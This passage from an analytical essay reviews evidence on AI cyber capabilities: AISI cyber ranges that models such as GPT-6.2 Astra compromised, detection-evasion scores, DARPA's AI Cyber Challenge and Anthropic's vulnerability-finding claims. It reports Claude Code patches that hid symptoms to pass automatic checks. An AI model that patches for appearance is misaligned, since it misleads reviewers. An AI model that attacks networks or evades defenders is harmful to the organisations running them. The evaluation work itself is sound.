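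The human teams were not made up of professionals. Tang and colleagues studied 41 of the 95 people who entered. Among them, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest. The second-place result also came from the best of 12 combinations, identified after the results were known. CAI had the same advantage in its comparison with people.

The human baseline was also unusual because the participants had an AI assistant with a choice of language models. Tang and colleagues read 2,299 messages that participants sent to it and concluded that vague prompts and missing context often held people back more than the model's reasoning did. Agents that wrote their own prompts avoided this problem. Participants with more expertise gave the assistant better instructions, while some beginners repeated the same question until they got an answer they liked.

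This makes the NeuroGrid results harder to interpret. A skilled supervisor might correct an agent's mistakes, while a poor one might mislead it. Neither contest tested the same agent both alone and with supervisors of different skill, so it is unclear how much the people on an AI team contributed to its NeuroGrid score.

Contests may soon stop providing a human baseline. Pogorelec reports that in Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company teams, AI agents had accounts on 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents, so the figures don't show that agents made them strong. But anyone comparing a new system with the leading teams would now mostly be comparing it with people who already use AI.

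### The UK government's test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges where a model must work through a whole network. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that AISI moved towards ranges partly because capture-the-flag challenges are less realistic and poorly represent monitoring by defenders. The table shows results up to December 2026.

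| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (a small, weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (an industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (a hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
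| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The figures for The Last Ones and Cooling Tower come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The figures for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra's total leaves out one run that an infrastructure fault cut short.

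The Last Ones contains a route planted for the attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with no intentionally planted route. It represents a company doing sensitive research, and the model has to gain control of the research section. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

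The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

AISI reports that both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built tools they lacked, behavior it had not seen on earlier ranges. The experiments are relevant to the reasoning claim because they leave a record of what the models did, whereas a model's written account of its thinking can be unfaithful. The test included no people, so it can't show whether the models reasoned better than human attackers would.

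### Was anyone defending?

In July 2026, AISI said that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual machines but still had no security team, human or automated, to investigate alerts or remove the intruder.

Other conditions made the attack easier. AISI switched off one group of Windows protections because they worked badly in the simulation, and the machines had only patches from before September 2026. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models therefore began "from a position of assumed compromise". AISI plans to correct this and to test starting positions outside and inside the network.

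AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is reasonable for the network as AISI actually ran it, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled human helper might improve the results. But AISI had meant the models to start from outside the network, and the results don't set a minimum for how well they would do from there.

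The models' safeguards against cyberattacks were also off. That was the right choice for measuring the models' capabilities, but the results may not show what an ordinary customer can do with the public version.

Even 12 successes in 12 runs leave some uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate starts at about 74%. More importantly, all 12 runs used the same network with the same configuration mistake.

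In September, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber skills, had found a limit in GPT-6 Astra that did not appear in the Zero Energy test. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model's capabilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two results may be compatible, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the configuration mistake made Zero Energy easier than intended. AISI's runs were also very long, and Irregular may have given the model less time.

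Irregular's separate scores suggest why a security team could matter. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 100% of Irregular's short network-attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required avoiding detection, it scored 52%, against 51% for Sol. If these tasks are a fair guide, the new model improved at breaking into networks but hardly improved at avoiding detection.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also cautioned that the results were not evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports his warning that detecting such an attack helps only if the defenders react in time. A median attack of 15.4 hours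 would give a team staffed around the clock a reasonable chance to react, but a company that reads its alerts the next morning could be too late.

### The missing human times

AISI did not test security professionals on these ranges. It has estimated how long The Last Ones would take a human expert, but an estimate can't show that a model is faster than people. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as AISI's prediction about Zero Energy was, although that prediction was about models.

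Diario TI, relaying another website, reports that NCSC specialists reviewed Zero Energy's design and found no complete route to the target. If this is accurate, it is the closest thing to a human result, but it does not show that the models beat the specialists. The specialists reviewed a design, while the models could spend many hours trying things on a running network. The configuration mistake would not have appeared in the design.

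For a proper baseline, professional attackers would need the same network, starting position, goal and amount of time as the models. Lin and colleagues give a rate of $60 an hour for a professional tester. At that rate, one 42.6-hour attempt would cost about $2,600, and even 12 attempts would cost little compared with five months of building the range.

AISI could also use Zero Energy to compare human analysts with an automated defender, a comparison the defence studies lack. GPT-6.2 Astra would attack many copies of the network, with experienced analysts defending some and the automated defender the others. The analysts and the automated defender would see the same alerts and have the same powers to isolate or restore machines. The range's records would provide the ground truth. To measure disruption and false alarms as well, AISI would have to add simulated users and include some copies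 with no attacker.

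## Are machine-found software flaws new knowledge?

Most knowledge claims in cyber security are hard to check, but the discovery of a software flaw is an exception. A flaw here means a mistake in a program that could help an attacker, for instance by exposing private data. Anyone with the program can try to reproduce the flaw, and the program's maintainers can confirm it. Many confirmed flaws also receive a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which helps to date the discovery.

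### Checking a reported flaw

A system usually supports its report of a flaw with an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. If the same input does this on somebody else's computer, the flaw exists, however the system found it. A failed attempt to reproduce it is less conclusive. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that crashed the program only when the input ran a second time, so systems that tried each input once threw away correct findings.

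Even a reproducible flaw may not be new, so reviewers also have to search for earlier reports. A zero-day is a flaw that the program's maintainers don't know about, but an attacker may have been using it for years without any public record.

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in widely used software, and it tries to establish when it found them without revealing them. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic runs a description of each flaw through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string. It publishes the string first, and the description once the maintainers have had time to fix the flaw. Finding a different text that produces the same string is practically impossible, so if the description matches the string, that proves Anthropic had the description by the day the string appeared. But the dates in Anthropic's ledger come from its own records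 and can be earlier than that day, so outsiders can't verify them. A hash also can't show that nobody else found the flaw first.

Other people had already found some of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. An earlier post by Garrity's company, VulnCheck, mentions a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that another security company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Claude may have found these flaws independently. If so, they were new to Claude but not new in history, in Boden's terms.

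A real mistake may also be harmless because attackers can't reach it, or can reach it only if they already control the machine. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, assessed 45 findings from AI scanning. Forty-one were real problems, but only 5 of these were vulnerabilities and the other 36 were ordinary bugs. Stenberg notes that AI tends to find problems no user has run into.

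Severity is more a matter of judgement. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Part of this gap would appear even if Claude's ratings were right on average, because Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look serious, and a group chosen that way will include many that Claude happened to rate too high. Severity can also depend on other flaws, since two minor mistakes may together give an attacker a way in.

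The last check is whether the patch fixes the flaw. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general programming tool, 63 known flaws, each with an input that triggered it. Its patches passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but human reviewers accepted the patches for only 33. Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, when a program got stuck in an endless loop, the tool might just limit the number of repetitions. Newer models would probably do better than the 2025 model used in the test, but a patch that stops a crash is still weak evidence that anyone, human or machine, has understood the flaw.

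### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025 DARPA held the final of a two-year contest for systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. Systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025).

| | Planted flaws | Real flaws |
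|---|---|---|
| Present in the programs | 63 | Unknown |
| Found by at least one team | 54 | 18 |
| Patched | 43 | 11 |

Maintainers had found and patched one of the 18 real flaws in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct real flaws, 12 of them patched.

DARPA reports that teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at a cost of about $152 per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this is the cost of one success, which could be proving that a flaw exists, patching it, judging a bug report or linking such results together. Several teams could also succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's count. That is still within the range of rewards that DARPA says companies pay people for reporting flaws, from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

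### What planted flaws can measure

The organisers knew about all 63 planted flaws, so they could calculate that the teams together had missed 9, or 14%. Nobody can calculate the share missed for the real flaws, because the 18 that DARPA counted might be nearly all of them or a small fraction.

Planted flaws also let researchers compare a system with simpler tools. The standard tool is a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and waits for a crash. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The teams' systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, and neither found the other 7. The researchers made the fuzzer's task easier by pointing it at the vulnerable parts of each program, so the systems' advantage on the harder flaws is fairly convincing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this advantage mainly to language models,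 which could work out what a complicated file format required instead of guessing.

The organisers also gave the systems 13 bug reports to judge, 5 of them deliberately false. One system judged 10 correctly and another 9. With real reports, somebody would have to establish which ones were wrong before scoring the systems.

The figure of 54 pools the results of seven systems, so, like a best-on-each-task score, it overstates what a company would find by installing one of them. The final ranking partly measured reliability, because the winner, Team Atlanta, built most of its lead after close rivals' systems had stopped working.

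The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand to keep them out of the models' training data, but based them on historical ones. A few were artificial back doors marked with the word "flag". A high score on planted flaws may not carry over to the mistakes that real programmers make. Finding a planted flaw also does not produce new knowledge, because the person who planted it already knew about it, so only the real flaws could count as discoveries.

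Researchers can partly measure what a system misses in real software by counting the flaws that people find after the system has scanned the code. Only flaws that were already there during the scan count as misses. The total is a minimum, since people may find more of them later.

### Anthropic's counts

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, claims that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Outsiders can't check most of these because the details are still private.

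Anthropic's scans of open-source software are easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the numbers of reports and patches for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
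| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models. By then, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate mainly measures whether the flaws are real. Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if it turns out to be already known, or if maintainers are unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach it. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without outside review, some at the maintainers' request.

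When Garrity looked at the ledger around early September, the confirmation rate was 91.4%. He doubted that rate because the ledger had 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones. The comparison is weaker than it seems because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to the description changes its hash, so a withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a false alarm. But duplicates were a real problem, and in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings duplicated its own other findings.

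The small number of patches drew the most criticism. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost nothing had been fixed and that the company was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic's May update explains that publishing details before users have installed a patch would put those users at risk. It says the count was low because maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before publication, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

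The 90-day period no longer explains much. Even if all 629 known patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have no known patch more than five months later. The rest may be due to unannounced fixes, overworked maintainers, and reports that maintainers didn't think worth acting on. *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes Anthropic's plan to move its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them.

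### What maintainers and customers found

The best-known outside result is Stenberg (2026), *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, published in May. According to Garrity's summary, Mythos reported five flaws in curl, of which three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced kinds of problems than earlier tools had.

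If 6% of Mythos's findings were false alarms in every project, the chance of three or more false alarms among five findings would be less than one in 500. So curl probably differs from the typical project. One likely reason is that earlier searches had left fewer real flaws to find. According to Stenberg's post, other AI tools had already examined curl and led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. When fewer real flaws remain, a larger share of what looks suspicious will turn out to be harmless.

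But by about mid-June, Stenberg had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl during 2026. Mythos missed any that were in the code it scanned but were found only afterwards. Comparing the dates would show how many it missed.

Palo Alto Networks, a large security company and Glasswing partner, had a better experience. Its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a scan of more than 130 of its products with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The company found 75 problems, which it grouped into 26 CVE entries, compared with fewer than five in a usual month. The increase is large, but the comparison is between a first full scan and routine months.

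About 30% of the findings were false positives, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026). If that is the share of reports that were wrong, Palo Alto Networks' staff had to reject about 32 reports to find 75 real flaws. This measure differs from the false-alarm rate of an intrusion detector, where even 0.1% can produce far more false alerts than real ones. The rate also varied widely with the information people gave the models, and the company spent a lot of time building the software around them.

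Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports similar experiences elsewhere. Cisco wrote that models make plausible but wrong claims so often that their unreviewed output is "worthless". XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, praised Mythos for examining source code but found that it sometimes overstated how much its findings mattered in practice.

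Anthropic's update includes a more favourable report from Cloudflare, which found 2,000 bugs and considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. This is the only one of these results that compares the model with people, and Anthropic doesn't give the false-positive rate for either.

### Would a smaller model have found them?

If other models could find the same flaws, that would weaken Anthropic's claim that Mythos is unusually capable, but it would not make the flaws any less new. Fort tested this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* for AISLE, which sells a competing system. He showed eight small or cheap models the function containing a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, which Anthropic had presented as a major find. All eight spotted the flaw. Only one of eight fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

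The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the models had been told where to look and what kind of mistake to look for. The objection is strong because much of the difficulty is in choosing one function out of many thousands. Fort acknowledges that his tests don't show that small models could find such flaws by themselves.

In a follow-up test, Fort gave six of the models the FreeBSD function before and after the fix, three times each. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the fixed version in 12 of 18. If a program had 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, and a model flagged every flawed function and two thirds of the sound ones, only about one warning in 670 would be correct. The real figure would probably be better, since recently repaired code looks more suspicious than most sound code, but such a model still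 needs other software or people to filter its output.

AISLE then built such software, a simple scanner that uses small models. Its *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw and can search a whole codebase without being told where to look. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two small models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run made that result less clear. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) presents another researcher's claim to have replicated Mythos's findings by organising the work of ordinary commercial models.

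New discoveries are better evidence than finding flaws that are already public, because testers looking for a public flaw at least know which program to search. AISLE says it has now also found new bugs in FreeBSD that the maintainers have confirmed. Fort reports more than 180 CVE entries from a system that AISLE has run since mid-2025, including all 12 flaws fixed in one OpenSSL release. Finding serious flaws in well-studied software therefore did not require Mythos.

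In its update, Anthropic accepts that generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, but maintains that they can't find the most sophisticated ones. As evidence that the model matters, it cites Mozilla's work on Firefox. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, but it may also have searched harder the second time. A fair test would give both models the same code, scaffold and budget before anyone knew which flaws the code contained, then count the confirmed flaws and the false alarms.

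### From single flaws to general rules

A confirmed flaw that nobody had reported is new knowledge, but only of a single case. Finding thousands of them doesn't by itself establish a general rule. Nearly half of the CVE entries on Anthropic's dashboard are out-of-bounds writes, in which a program stores data outside the memory set aside for it, a mistake programmers have known about for decades. An individual flaw could still be new in a way that its broad label doesn't show, but the published categories don't indicate a new class of flaw.

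Palo Alto Networks wrote in May that the models "only find new attacks, not new attack techniques". That was one company's experience after about five weeks of testing, and it may have changed since.

Showing that a system found a new class of flaw would take more evidence than showing that it found a single new flaw. In 2018, researchers published Spectre, a weakness in how processors guess which instructions they will need next. It counted as a new class because the same idea applied to many processors, and other people used it to find further variants. A system could be credited with a new class if it described a type of mistake that existing categories didn't cover, and people then found that mistake in programs the system had never been given.

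Systems in DARPA's contest took a small step in this direction. One program contained the same mistake in five places within a long function. Three systems patched some of these places without an input that triggered the flaw there, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that some had recognised the pattern. Those systems had generalised from one instance to others, though only within a single function and for a familiar kind of mistake.

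There is less evidence for new defensive methods. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) discuss 16 tasks where AI agents might help defenders. One is to keep changing a network's addresses so that an attacker's information goes out of date, and another is to repair a program during an attack. But these are existing ideas that people found too slow or laborious to use widely. The paper argues that agents could make them practical, but this does not show that an agent has invented a method or that one works on unfamiliar networks.

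A new detection rule would be fairly easy to test. Suppose the night-shift defender proposes a rule that would have caught 18 of the last 20 known intrusions on its company's network. The company could finalize the rule and send it to five other companies, which would run it alongside their existing rules. If it caught 15 of 20 intrusions at those companies, including several that the existing rules missed, and raised few false alarms, it would probably be useful beyond the first company. If it caught only 3, the defender would have mostly learned patterns specific to its own network. In either case, someone would have to check whether another security team had already written the same rule.
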